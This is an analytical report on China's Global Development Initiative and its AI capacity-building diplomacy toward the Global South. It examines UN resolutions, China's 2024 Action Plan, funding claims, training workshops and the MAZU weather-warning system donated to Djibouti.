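# China's Global Development Initiative and AI Capacity-Building for the Global South

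## What is the Global Development Initiative, and how did AI become part of it?

The Global Development Initiative (GDI) is China's framework for development cooperation. China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed it at the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 2021, and the Chinese government has since used the name for many different aid projects, training courses, funds and forums in poorer countries. The founding papers mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) only once, in passing. Four years later, China's premier launched an international AI initiative at a GDI meeting in New York.

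The GDI is meant for what Chinese officials call the Global South, a loose political name for developing countries. China counts itself among them, and a spokesman for its aid agency called it a "natural member" of the group, according to *China pioneers Digital South project in interests of tech equality* (Zhou, 2025). Membership lets Beijing describe its aid as "South-South cooperation" between equals rather than charity from a rich donor.

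AI capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data, models and institutions it needs to use, build and regulate AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for it in *人工智能能力建设的创新自愿筹资备选方案* (2025), a UN report on voluntary ways to fund it. He warned that without such help, many countries may end up only consuming AI that others designed, or supplying the resources for it.

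### What Xi proposed

China proposed the Global Development Initiative (GDI) during the pandemic, which had set back the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets on poverty, health, schooling and other areas that UN members adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. *Five years on, China's Global Development Initiative delivers tangible progress* (Liu and He, 2026), an anniversary article for the state news agency Xinhua, cites UN figures from 2021 showing that extreme poverty rose in 2020 for the first time in more than 20 years, with 119 to 124 million people pushed back into it. The goals are still badly off course. In the latest UN data the article cites, 36 percent of the targets with trend data are on track or making moderate progress, and 15 percent have fallen below their 2015 levels. China tied the GDI to this "2030 Agenda", which every UN member had already adopted, so other governments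 had little to object to.

Xi (2021), in *Bolstering Confidence and Jointly Overcoming Difficulties To Build a Better World*, listed six commitments: to put development first, to centre it on people, to spread its benefits to every country, to drive it through innovation, to keep it in harmony with nature, and to aim for practical results. Most of this is general, but a few concrete items sit inside it. Under harmony with nature Xi promised that China would build no new coal-fired power plants abroad. Under results, Xi repeated a pledge of $3 billion in international assistance over three years. The same passage has the eight priority areas:

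- reducing poverty
- food security
- vaccines and the wider response to COVID-19
- finance for development
- climate change and greener growth
- industrialization
- the digital economy
- connectivity

The day after the speech, China's UN ambassador sent the Secretary-General a fuller version. Zhang (2021), in *Letter dated 22 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, listed eight principles, adding "global development partnership" and "synergy" with other programmes to Xi's six. Chinese officials have since settled on six.

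People often confuse the GDI with the Belt and Road Initiative, the infrastructure drive that Xi began in 2013 and one of the programmes Zhang named under "synergy". Samuel Garrett, a researcher at the United States Studies Centre in Australia, compared them in 2023. Chinese banks financed the Belt and Road largely with loans, and over the previous three years more than $78 billion of Chinese lending had ended in renegotiation or write-offs. The GDI relies more on small grants, training and capacity-building, and its money passes through the government's aid agency. Its first projects included food for 3,600 children in Nepal, tablet computers in Bolivia and firefighting capacity in Mongolia.

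The distinction holds for the early projects, but Chinese publicity does not follow it. *全球发展倡议提出五年* (刘, 2026), a People's Daily feature for the GDI's fifth anniversary, illustrates the initiative with a sea bridge in Malaysia and a water-supply project for the Nigerian capital, both the work of Chinese construction companies.

Xi has since added three sibling initiatives:

- The Global Security Initiative (April 2022) treats security as a precondition for development.
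- The Global Civilization Initiative (March 2023) promotes cultural exchange, non-interference and each state's right to define its own modernization.
- The Global Governance Initiative (September 2025) calls for reform of international institutions, with the UN at the centre and a larger say for developing countries.

Garrett regards the first three initiatives, including the GDI, as a counter-narrative to the US-backed "rules-based international order" because they rank economic development above individual rights. The China-Global South Project's *Why You Should Pay More Attention to China's Global Development Initiative* (2022) similarly describes development as a new area of competition between Chinese and Western "discourse power", the ability to set the terms of debate.

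### Institutions and money

The GDI has no founding treaty. Its political arm is the Group of Friends of the GDI, a caucus of UN member states that China launched in New York in January 2022. It had more than 60 members when Garrett wrote and 88 by September 2026. Members meet at UN offices and issue joint statements, for example on food security and the aid that rich countries have promised but not paid. Chinese officials also say that more than 130 countries and international organizations take part in the GDI, a wider and less clearly defined group. Garrett thought the lack of detail had helped China win early support.

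The China International Development Cooperation Agency (CIDCA), the government's aid agency, does much of the practical work. It draws on a project pool, which is best understood as a register, because a project's inclusion doesn't prove that the Chinese state paid for it. The first entries in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of First-batch Projects of GDI Project Pool* are modest aid schemes in Cambodia that CIDCA and China's commerce ministry carry out with UN agencies. Other entries have no known government budget. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *Cultivating Digital Capacity, Sharing Development Benefits* (2026) gives the example of C Star, an entrepreneurship course for young Africans that the China Merchants Foundation pays for and a company in the same group runs.

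CIDCA's main instrument for working with international organizations is the Global Development and South-South Cooperation Fund. China gave an older fund this name in 2022 and raised its capital to $4 billion. The *Progress Report on the Global Development Initiative 2025* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that by September 2025 the fund had supported more than 180 projects in over 60 countries, carried out by bodies such as the World Food Programme. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) provides some confirmation from outside the Chinese government. Its representative in China told People's Daily that UNDP and China had carried out more than 35 projects in 24 countries with the fund's money. Because UNDP is a partner in these projects, not an auditor, its count is good evidence that they took place but weaker evidence of what they achieved.

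The headline totals are much larger than the fund. In *Address by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the high-level meeting*, Li (2025) said that over $23 billion had been "mobilized" and more than 1,800 projects launched in four years. A year later, 伍 (2026) reported CIDCA's own fifth-anniversary figures for Xinhua's website in *国合署介绍全球发展倡议5周年落实成效*.

| Date | Source | Money | Projects | People trained |
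|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | $14 billion in the capital pool; $4 billion South-South fund | more than 1,800 | 60,000 |
| 23 September 2025 | Li | over $23 billion | more than 1,800 | no figure |
| 21 September 2026 | Liu and He | more than $23 billion | over 1,800 | more than 200,000 |
| 29 September 2026 | CIDCA, in 伍 | over $20 billion | more than 2,000 | more than 200,000 |

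The drop from $23 billion to $20 billion is probably rounding, since CIDCA's Chinese phrase means "twenty-something billion". If so, the figures also show no growth over the year. A broader definition explains the jump in trainees better than a tripling of courses in twelve months. The ministry counted people who completed training "under the GDI framework", while CIDCA counted everyone trained through China's human-resources cooperation with developing countries.

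The $23 billion "mobilized" includes money from government, companies and financial institutions, according to CIDCA. The foreign ministry said the Global Development Capital Pool, through which China gathers contributions to the GDI, includes co-funding, donations for a named purpose and "match funding by beneficiaries". The total may therefore include gifts from charities and money that recipients put up themselves. Some of it may also have to be repaid, since financial institutions mostly lend or invest. Neither Li nor CIDCA separated grants from loans, Chinese money from other people's, or sums promised from sums paid out. The figure may be accurate as a total of money mobilized, but it does not show how much aid was spent, and nobody can calculate that amount from it.

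### From "digital economy" to AI

Xi's 2021 speech did not mention AI. Zhang's concept paper mentioned it once, in a line urging cooperation on "big data, 5G and artificial intelligence". AI fit naturally into the priority area called digital economy, under which Zhang listed digital infrastructure, technology transfer and closing technological gaps. China built a yearly event on this priority area, the GDI Digital Cooperation Forum. The World Internet Conference, a China-based body for internet policy, traces the forum back to 2022.

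Meanwhile, China developed its AI diplomacy under other names. It issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, 78/311. That September China announced its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the Action Plan). The foreign ministry's 2025 progress report then included several of these efforts in the GDI's record. Its digital-economy chapter lists the Global AI Governance Initiative and China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and credits "GDI partners" with promoting the UN resolution.

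China publicly linked AI to the GDI on 23 September 2025, at a high-level meeting on the GDI that it held at UN headquarters. Guterres, the presidents of Kazakhstan, Iraq and Angola, and ministers from more than 30 countries attended, according to Xinhua's *China ready to work with all parties to implement Global Development Initiative* (2025). In his speech, Li Qiang proposed an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" and promised money for digital capacity-building.

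The full text of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) is short. It calls on all countries to run "AI+" campaigns of five kinds, each suited to national conditions:

- Public well-being covers AI in health care, such as assisted diagnosis and telemedicine for remote regions, and in education.
- Technological advancement is about using AI to shorten research cycles and join up scientific disciplines.
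- Industrial application means renewing old industries, fostering new ones and keeping supply chains stable.
- Cultural prosperity includes digital preservation and AI-aided restoration of cultural treasures.
- Talent cultivation means shared teaching resources, exchanges and a system for training AI specialists.

Nearly every sentence in the five sections is about what "we should" do. The initiative has no budget, deadline or measure of success, and it assigns no task to China in particular. The governments at the meeting welcomed it, according to Xinhua, and doing so did not require them to change anything at home.

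Li said that over the next five years China would set up a funding programme for digital capacity-building inside the Global Development Capital Pool. The programme would support the GDI's "Digital South" initiative, but Li did not give an amount.

Digital South, like the GDI itself, is a programme that groups many separate activities under one heading. In April 2026 Tang Ying, who directs CIDCA's Global Development Promotion Center, sorted the projects into four categories: building skills, planning and design, infrastructure, and applications for daily life. Tang and Lu (2026) report in *Beefing Up Digital Cooperation under GDI* that completed work included technology classrooms, internet access for schools and smart medical services. Much of this is ordinary digital aid with little or no AI in it. The label also covers meetings. Xinhua's *GDI-themed youth event held in Bangkok to advance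 Digital South cooperation* (2026) describes three days of workshops, a roundtable, a classroom donation and a visit to a Thai technical college. Some projects are older than the funding. People's Daily Overseas Edition presents a school technology classroom in Laos under the Digital South brand, but a Shenzhen foundation opened it in July 2024, more than a year before Li spoke.

In April 2026, Tang Ying mentioned a special fund for digital capacity-building, which People's Daily Overseas Edition says was created in 2025. Neither gave a figure for the fund. CIDCA's anniversary totals in September 2026 did not separate digital projects from the rest, so none of these official accounts includes a budget for Digital South or a record of what China has spent on it. Li placed the fund in the capital pool, while the newspaper placed it under the South-South fund. If the newspaper is right, money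 for the new programme could come from the existing $4 billion rather than add to it.

### How formal is the link?

Li's promise is the strongest link between AI and the GDI because it expressly placed a funding programme for digital capacity-building under the initiative. In December 2025, CIDCA said China would hold 200 training programmes on the digital economy and AI for Global South countries over five years. China Daily (2025) had carried a text on digital cooperation under the GDI the previous month. Its passage on AI calls for support for open-source communities, cooperation on computing power, data and talent, and help for the Global South in "strengthening AI capacity building".

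Elsewhere the connection is looser than the anniversary articles suggest. The text of the AI+ initiative refers to the UN's 2030 Agenda but never to the GDI. The GDI appears only in the ministry's one-sentence introduction, which says that China presented the initiative at a meeting on the GDI. The Action Plan is also only loosely tied to the GDI. Li praised it in the GDI speech, but in a passage on what China had done for scientific and technological cooperation "over the years", after the paragraph with the GDI's own totals. The digital-economy chapter of the 2025 progress report omits the plan but covers the Global AI Governance Initiative and satellite images of Africa. If officials had thought of the plan as a GDI product from the start, they would probably have included it in that chapter.

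China more likely developed its AI offers as a separate line of diplomacy and placed them under the GDI as AI became more important. By September 2026, CIDCA was naming AI as an area where it planned to expand cooperation in the GDI's next stage. Because AI was added late and only in part, China's AI effort is hard to measure. The GDI's billions in funding and 2,000 projects cover rice, wells, vaccines and classrooms as well as software, and the official totals do not show how much of the money or how many of the projects are for AI.

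## What do the 2024 UN resolution and China's action plan commit anyone to?

China's AI offers to developing countries are based on two texts from 2024, and neither commits any government to much. The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/311, a list of recommendations, on 1 July. Its one firm instruction is for the UN Secretary-General to write a report. In the Action Plan, announced on 25 September, China promised training for developing countries, including ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. The rest of the plan lists things that China is "ready to" do, with no budget or dates.

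### What the resolution asks for

The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, opens by stating that gaps in AI and other digital technology are widening between and within countries, and that many developing countries lack the internet connections, skills and expertise to keep up. Its stated aim is for all UN members to have "equal opportunities" to design and develop AI as well as use it. The resolution covers only civilian AI.

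Fifteen numbered paragraphs follow, addressed to different groups:

- Governments should write AI into their national development plans and invest in it. Developed countries, and "developing countries in a position to do so", should share knowledge, train people and cooperate on joint research laboratories and AI centres.
- UN agencies should study the problem, report on progress and give countries tailored help, but only within their existing mandates and resources.
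- Companies have no paragraph of their own. They appear beside universities, the media and civil society in a list of those who should cooperate more and remove barriers facing women, people with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples and others.

The wording about developing countries "in a position to do so" suits China because it lets China act as a donor while still calling itself a developing country.

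The Assembly also asked for more financing but did not specify how much or who should pay. This matters most for the poorest countries. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres explained that where digital infrastructure is weak, returns are often too low to attract enough private investment, so countries may have to rely on their own revenue, philanthropy or aid. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members, and 84 percent of the least developed countries, also had no national AI strategy to fund.

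The resolution encourages technology transfer, but "on mutually agreed terms". A company or government that owns a technology can therefore refuse to share it, or charge for it.

The only required follow-up is in the last paragraph. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report at its 80th session, which began in September 2025, on the challenges developing countries face in AI capacity-building and how to address them. He had to do this "within existing resources, processes and documents", which means without extra money and perhaps as part of another report. Guterres wrote the funding report for the previous session, in response to a request UN members made in the Global Digital Compact, a separate agreement from September 2024, so it doesn't fulfil this request. Governments don't have to report on anything they do under 78/311.

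The UN has continued this work through other channels. In July 2026, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). He was still preparing recommendations for a global AI fund.

### Why it binds nobody

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can make recommendations to member states but cannot bind them, except on matters such as the UN's own budget. In resolution 78/311, the Assembly therefore "encourages", "calls upon" and "supports", and a government can ignore the resolution without breaking any law.

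The Assembly adopted the text without a vote. In this procedure, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the resolution passes with no record of who supported it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, later said the Assembly had adopted it "unanimously", which is a little too strong, since governments with doubts could keep quiet. The procedure is routine. The United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide* records that the Assembly adopted four resolutions this way on the same day, and that the other three created international days for fair play, the Kiswahili language and conjoined twins.

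Co-sponsorship is better evidence of support, because a government has to put its name to the draft. The draft of 25 June 2024, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), had 28 sponsors, including China, Cuba, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zambia but no Western government. By the time the resolution was adopted, it had 143 sponsors, according to Wang's *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), and the United States had joined them. Sponsorship does not oblige a government to pay for anything or change its policies.

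Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called the resolution "largely symbolic", which is a fair description of its legal force. The resolution has been more useful politically, because China could present its later plan and diplomatic group as ways of carrying out a request from the whole UN membership.

### The American resolution

China's resolution was the Assembly's second on AI. The United States proposed the first, 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024, also without a vote. The American representative said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.

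The two texts overlap a great deal and differ mainly in how much space they give to risk. In both, the Assembly resolves to bridge "artificial intelligence and other digital divides". Both exclude military AI, call for technology transfer on agreed terms, and raise concerns about algorithmic bias and about languages missing from training data.

The American-drafted resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is much more detailed about safeguards than Resolution 78/311. It encourages governments to promote testing of AI systems before release, ways for users to report faults and misuse, labels on AI-generated content, privacy protection and human oversight of automated decisions. It also calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law.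 Resolution 78/311 has none of these measures, and although it requires respect for human rights in several places, it does so only in general terms.

The Chinese text is more practical on development. The Americans had already asked for funding, skills and computing resources for poorer countries. China added a list of ways to cooperate, such as training courses, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres, along with support for "South-South" cooperation and the request for a report.

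Commentators sometimes credit resolution 78/311 with more than it contains. Carlos Correa heads the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up. In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (2024), he wrote that the resolution calls for robust frameworks against misuse and cyberattacks. The text mentions malicious use as a risk, but it doesn't call for any such framework. Correa more accurately highlights its favourable mention of open models, which developing countries can adapt without building their own, though the Assembly noted "potential risks" as well as benefits.

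China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, also described the resolution generously, saying China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI. The resolution gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation, but only an "important role" in AI capacity-building.

China and the United States supported each other's resolutions. China was one of 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, though Bloomberg News reported that it joined at the last minute. Fu called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role". Neither resolution obliged its sponsors to do anything, so each government gave up little by supporting the other's. Their mutual support still shows that in 2024 they could agree on a common vocabulary for civilian AI.

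### The clause on business

In paragraph 6 of the Chinese resolution, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Ten days before the resolution was adopted, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. On the day of adoption, Fu tied the paragraph to these restrictions. He called on Washington to drop the "sanctions" and, ABC News reported, said that China did not think American actions fostered an inclusive business environment.

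The American resolution had already used nearly the same phrase in a long paragraph about companies, where the Assembly only "recognizes the need" for more collaboration between the public and private sectors to create such an environment. China's version has a paragraph to itself and is addressed to the whole "international community", which includes governments. That makes it easier to quote against government restrictions.

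The paragraph is still a weak tool for that purpose. It doesn't mention sanctions, investment rules or export controls, and it applies to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, so a government that restricts technology on security grounds can argue that it is complying. The United States co-sponsored the text while preparing the rule that Fu criticized, so it evidently did not think the paragraph would prevent the rule.

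China has continued to make this argument elsewhere. In December 2026, the Assembly again adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful uses of technology in the context of international security. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Chinese state media report, quotes the foreign ministry as saying that building barriers in science and technology goes against what people want. The December resolution is not a sequel to 78/311. China doesn't appear to have sponsored another Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building since 2024, though this is not certain.

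The 2024 consensus would be harder to repeat. In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft on the UN's role in discussing AI and development. An Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Zambia, which had sponsored both 2024 drafts, abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next UN dialogue on AI governance. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

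### What China offered in the Action Plan

Wang announced the Action Plan at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted at UN headquarters. In the *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents the plan as a way to carry out resolution 78/311. Neither the plan nor Wang's speech mentions the GDI, which is further evidence that China connected the two later.

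The plan begins with five goals:

- connecting AI and digital infrastructure
- applying AI in industry, farming and environmental work, under the label "AI Plus" that Li Qiang's initiative used a year later
- improving AI literacy and training
- making data more secure and diverse
- keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable

The plan then lists ten actions by China. Wang said that China "will take" all ten, but the plan describes China as only "ready to" cooperate on most of them and uses "will" only for training.

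| Area | What China offers | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | joint development of AI infrastructure; joint laboratories | "is ready to" |
| Models and applications | joint research on models; uses in health care, farming, education, manufacturing and climate work; a cooperation platform; open-source communities | "is ready to" |
| Training | short and medium-term programmes; ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 | "will" |
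| Public literacy | spreading knowledge of AI online and in person, with attention to women and children | "is ready to" |
| Data and languages | language and data resources; data infrastructure | "is ready to" |
| Policy exchange | sharing practice in testing, certification and regulation | "is ready to" |

Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* includes another translation of Wang's speech that makes the same distinction. China is "willing to" cooperate on infrastructure and models but "will provide" training, so the difference is not an accident of the ministry's English. "Ready to" is an invitation, so another government has to respond, and the two sides then have to agree on what to build and who pays.

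The ten workshops are the only numerical target. China had already held one in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat, and Wang said representatives of nearly 40 countries attended. China promised ten more, "primarily aimed at fellow developing countries". This target is easy to check, but it is also easy to meet because the plan sets no minimum length, number of trainees or level of skill, so a two-day seminar for officials would count the same as a month of technical training.

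The omissions are more serious for a country that wants to build its own AI systems. The plan doesn't specify how much computing power China would supply, which models it would share, or whether recipients would get grants, loans or commercial contracts. It names no agency to run the work and sets up no way to report on progress. Some of it also reads as trade promotion. China offers to deepen cooperation on the AI "industry and supply chain", and Chinese AI companies are "ready to engage" with other countries. That could bring useful investment, but the plan doesn't distinguish it from aid.

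The section on data is also cautiously worded. China supports the "orderly and free" flow of data across borders "in accordance with the law", which leaves each government free to restrict it. It aims to "explore the possibility" of a global platform for sharing data.

The action plan's fifth goal is about safety. In it, China supports UN-based frameworks for assessing AI risks, with standards that work across countries and take developing countries' interests into account. It also calls for joint risk assessments of AI research and applications, but none of the plan's ten actions sets one up. The closest is the tenth, in which China offers to share its policies and technical practice in testing, evaluation, certification and regulation, which might be useful to a country writing its first AI law. The plan does not commit China to test models before exporting them, to tell recipients about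 known faults or to let outsiders examine its systems.

In his speech Wang said that China was making sure AI is "always under human control". He also set out three principles for governing AI: a balanced approach, fairness for all countries, and decisions through the UN. On fairness, he warned against building walls and "decoupling", the term for cutting technological ties with China. On decisions through the UN, he criticized governments that judge AI only by their own values. He didn't name the United States, but it was the obvious target of the remark about walls.

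### The Group of Friends

Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. It held its first meeting at UN headquarters on 3 December 2024, with China and Zambia as co-chairs. UN Web TV's description of the meeting, *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, lists the texts the group would follow up. They include the Action Plan, which only China had issued, as well as resolution 78/311 and the Global Digital Compact, which the whole General Assembly had adopted.

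Representatives of more than 80 countries attended the meeting. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia among them. The figure shows wide interest, but attending is not the same as joining the group.

It is an informal caucus, like the separate Group of Friends of the GDI. Members of such groups can share information, invite experts, agree on a position and speak together in UN debates. On the day the Assembly adopted 78/311, for example, Croatia spoke for one such group in favour of the "responsibility to protect" populations from atrocities, and Venezuela spoke for another against it. But these groups can't pass resolutions, bind their members or make anyone pay for a project.

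The AI group, for example, held an event at UN headquarters on 6 May 2025 with more than 100 representatives of over 70 countries and international organizations, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025). The association, a national science body, organized the event with the two countries' UN missions.

Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* gives a more suspicious account of the group's purpose. Fu based the group's work on Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the article argues that China uses terms such as "multilateralism" to promote state-centred rules over ones that stress individual rights. Elsewhere, Lingua Sinica adds that "friendship" in Chinese diplomacy usually carries an expectation that partners will accommodate China's core interests. Many countries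 use the name "group of friends" at the UN, so the word alone proves little. Basing the group's work on Xi's initiative is stronger evidence, because it lets China present its own approach as the starting point at regular meetings. Governments can attend without accepting that approach, but any that want computing power or training from China must negotiate for it separately.

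## What has China delivered to developing countries so far?

By late 2026 China had run a few short AI courses for foreign officials and given Djibouti a weather-warning system. Chinese companies have probably reached far more people by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Those releases are business decisions rather than aid, so they are poor evidence of whether the government has kept its promises.

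### The promise of ten workshops

The Action Plan's ten workshops and seminars were due by the end of 2025. Four months after that deadline, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Group of Friends that it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, "bringing together nearly 200 representatives from member states" (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). That figure probably covers only the workshops, because more than 120 people attended the meeting where Fu spoke, according to *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) by CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai.

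Only two of the three workshops count towards the promise, because China held the first before it announced the plan. The second was a six-day course at Tsinghua University in Beijing (China Daily, 2025). The third opened at East China Normal University in October 2025, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, reported on a session later that week.

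Other courses might make up some of the difference. China Daily also reported on training that the World Internet Conference ran with the GSMA, a trade body for mobile phone operators. SMU, a university in Singapore, reports that one of its professors spoke at a workshop in Guangzhou but does not say who organized it. According to CGAIG (2026), China's science ministry hosted a two-week programme, but it took place after the deadline.

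| Date | Course | Who came | Source | Counts towards the ten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | first workshop, Shanghai | representatives of nearly 40 countries | Wang | no, before the promise |
| May 2025 | second workshop, Beijing | 37 people from 35 developing countries | China Daily | yes |
| June 2025 | course for officials, Shanghai | officials from nine countries, including Britain and Singapore | China Daily | unclear |
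| October 2025 | third workshop, Shanghai | officials from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe | CGTN | yes |
| November 2025 | Asia-Pacific workshop, Guangzhou | "representatives from around the world" | SMU | unclear |
| April 2026 | science ministry programme, Shanghai | 21 people from 12 developing countries | CGAIG | no, after the deadline |

The public record doesn't show whether China kept its promise. It delivered two of the ten if only the numbered workshops count, but may well have passed ten if any AI seminar for foreign officials does. China trained more than 200,000 people in the GDI's first five years. At 30 people to a class, that would be over 1,300 courses a year, and the eight AI courses needed to reach ten would hardly stand out. The Action Plan's loose wording allows this broader count, but Fu did not use it when he had the chance to report a higher number.

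### What the courses taught

The workshops were mainly for policymakers. *BRI meets AI*, an opinion article in China Daily (Mi, 2025), describes classes, discussions and field visits at the first two workshops, covering subjects from national AI strategies to global governance. Participants in the third visited the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and learned about Chinese uses of AI in health care, according to CGTN. Experts from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, helped write lessons on AI governance for the June 2025 course.

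This could be useful to a government without an AI strategy, and most of the least developed countries had none in 2024. Six days is long enough to compare laws and meet regulators, but too short to train an engineer. The courses also promote Chinese products and Chinese regulation. Mi writes that many participants "particularly valued" examples of Chinese companies' AI in use in Belt and Road Initiative countries.

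The evidence that the training worked is mostly praise from attendees. Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, praised China's "humility and generosity" at the Beijing workshop, but Zambia leads the Group of Friends with China. A Kenyan official there hoped to bring home "valuable insights". None of these accounts includes a test of what participants learned or any follow-up after they returned to their ministries, and an independent study would need both.

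### China's own progress report

In October 2026 China released a Progress Report on the Action Plan at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. The report covers two years of results, lessons and case studies, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of a briefing by foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun. The full text does not seem to have circulated widely. The official summaries don't give the number of workshops, trainees or projects, or the amount spent. Xinhua's English account, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), omits the report's conclusions.

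According to the Chinese summary, one of those conclusions was that access to technology is the starting point and independent development is the goal. Guo added that every country has the right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development". That is a useful but demanding standard for judging everything else China has offered. A week of seminars or a donated system would meet it only if the recipients could later do something by themselves that they couldn't do before.

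### The pledges of July 2026

China had already made a new set of promises by then. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, announced three things for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars
- AI application centres with six groupings: the African Union, the Arab League, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and CELAC, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean
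- use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system, in 30 countries

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, that is seven or eight people per country each year, or 38 over the whole period. Thirty-eight well-trained officials could staff a regulator in a small country but would make little difference in Nigeria or Indonesia. Xi did not specify how long the courses would last or how many places would go to engineers rather than officials.

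The pledge is still a large increase on the Group of Friends workshops, which brought in roughly 100 people a year, but it may not be entirely new. In December 2025, China's aid agency promised 200 digital and AI training programmes over five years. If each took 25 people, slightly more than attended the science ministry's course, they would provide 5,000 places, the same number Xi pledged. He may have been announcing the same programmes again, in which case some of the places will go to people studying online trade or digital payments.

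The plan for the centres is vaguer. Xi gave no budget or locations, and he did not say whether a centre would give African researchers computing time or be an office that introduces Chinese suppliers to buyers. The six groupings also overlap. Egypt, for example, belongs to the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS. A China-SCO centre already exists. *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026) includes an interview with its director, Pan Jingyu, who talked about affordable Chinese models and the risk of cyberattacks but not about what the centre had done for SCO members.

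On the day of Xi's speech, the National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's economic planning agency, issued an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan with other departments. It is separate from the foreign ministry's 2024 plan and covers more of the economy. Its eight areas include data, computing power, industry, talent and technical standards, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). The plan lists support for developing countries alongside cross-border data flows and "transnational industrial cooperation platforms", so it is partly about trade. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) mentions no budget or numerical target for developing countries.

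The commission also published ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad, its third such collection in three years. Because the government picks the cases, they can show what kinds of project exist but not how often projects succeed. Other lists of examples have the same problem. In a commentary for the World Internet Conference, a Fudan University researcher illustrates China's "AI+" initiative with a 5,300-hectare farming project in Mozambique, mines in Tajikistan, urban security systems in Pakistan and a translation centre in Malaysia. The farm uses drones and China's BeiDou satellite navigation, which may involve little AI. Chinese and local companies built the translation centre together. The researcher doesn't say who paid for any of the four examples or whether they began before the initiative.

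### MAZU in Djibouti

MAZU is the easiest of the July pledges to track because China has already handed over a system. It is named after a Chinese sea goddess, and the name also stands for "Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal". The China Meteorological Administration, the national weather service, presents it as a contribution to Early Warnings for All, a UN campaign to ensure that disaster warnings protect everyone.

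The system combines data from China's Fengyun weather satellites with AI forecasting models and turns the forecasts into warnings for officials and the public. *WAIC highlights China's practical AI solutions, growing role in Global South cooperation* (Feng and Zhang, 2026) reports that the system reached Djibouti in two stages. In July 2025, China donated version 1.0, a software agent that warns a city about several kinds of hazard. A year later, at the Shanghai conference, the Chinese weather service handed over version 2.0, which is designed to work with version 1.0 and adds a terminal with its own weather chip and forecasting model.

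The upgrade reduces the forecasting grid's spacing from nine kilometres to three. Djibouti covers about 23,000 square kilometres, so the number of grid squares over the country rises from fewer than 300 to about 2,600. A finer grid can help forecasters distinguish a storm over the capital from one over the nearby desert. The new system forecasts up to three days ahead and updates every six hours. A terminal with a built-in chip also suits a country with little computing power of its own.

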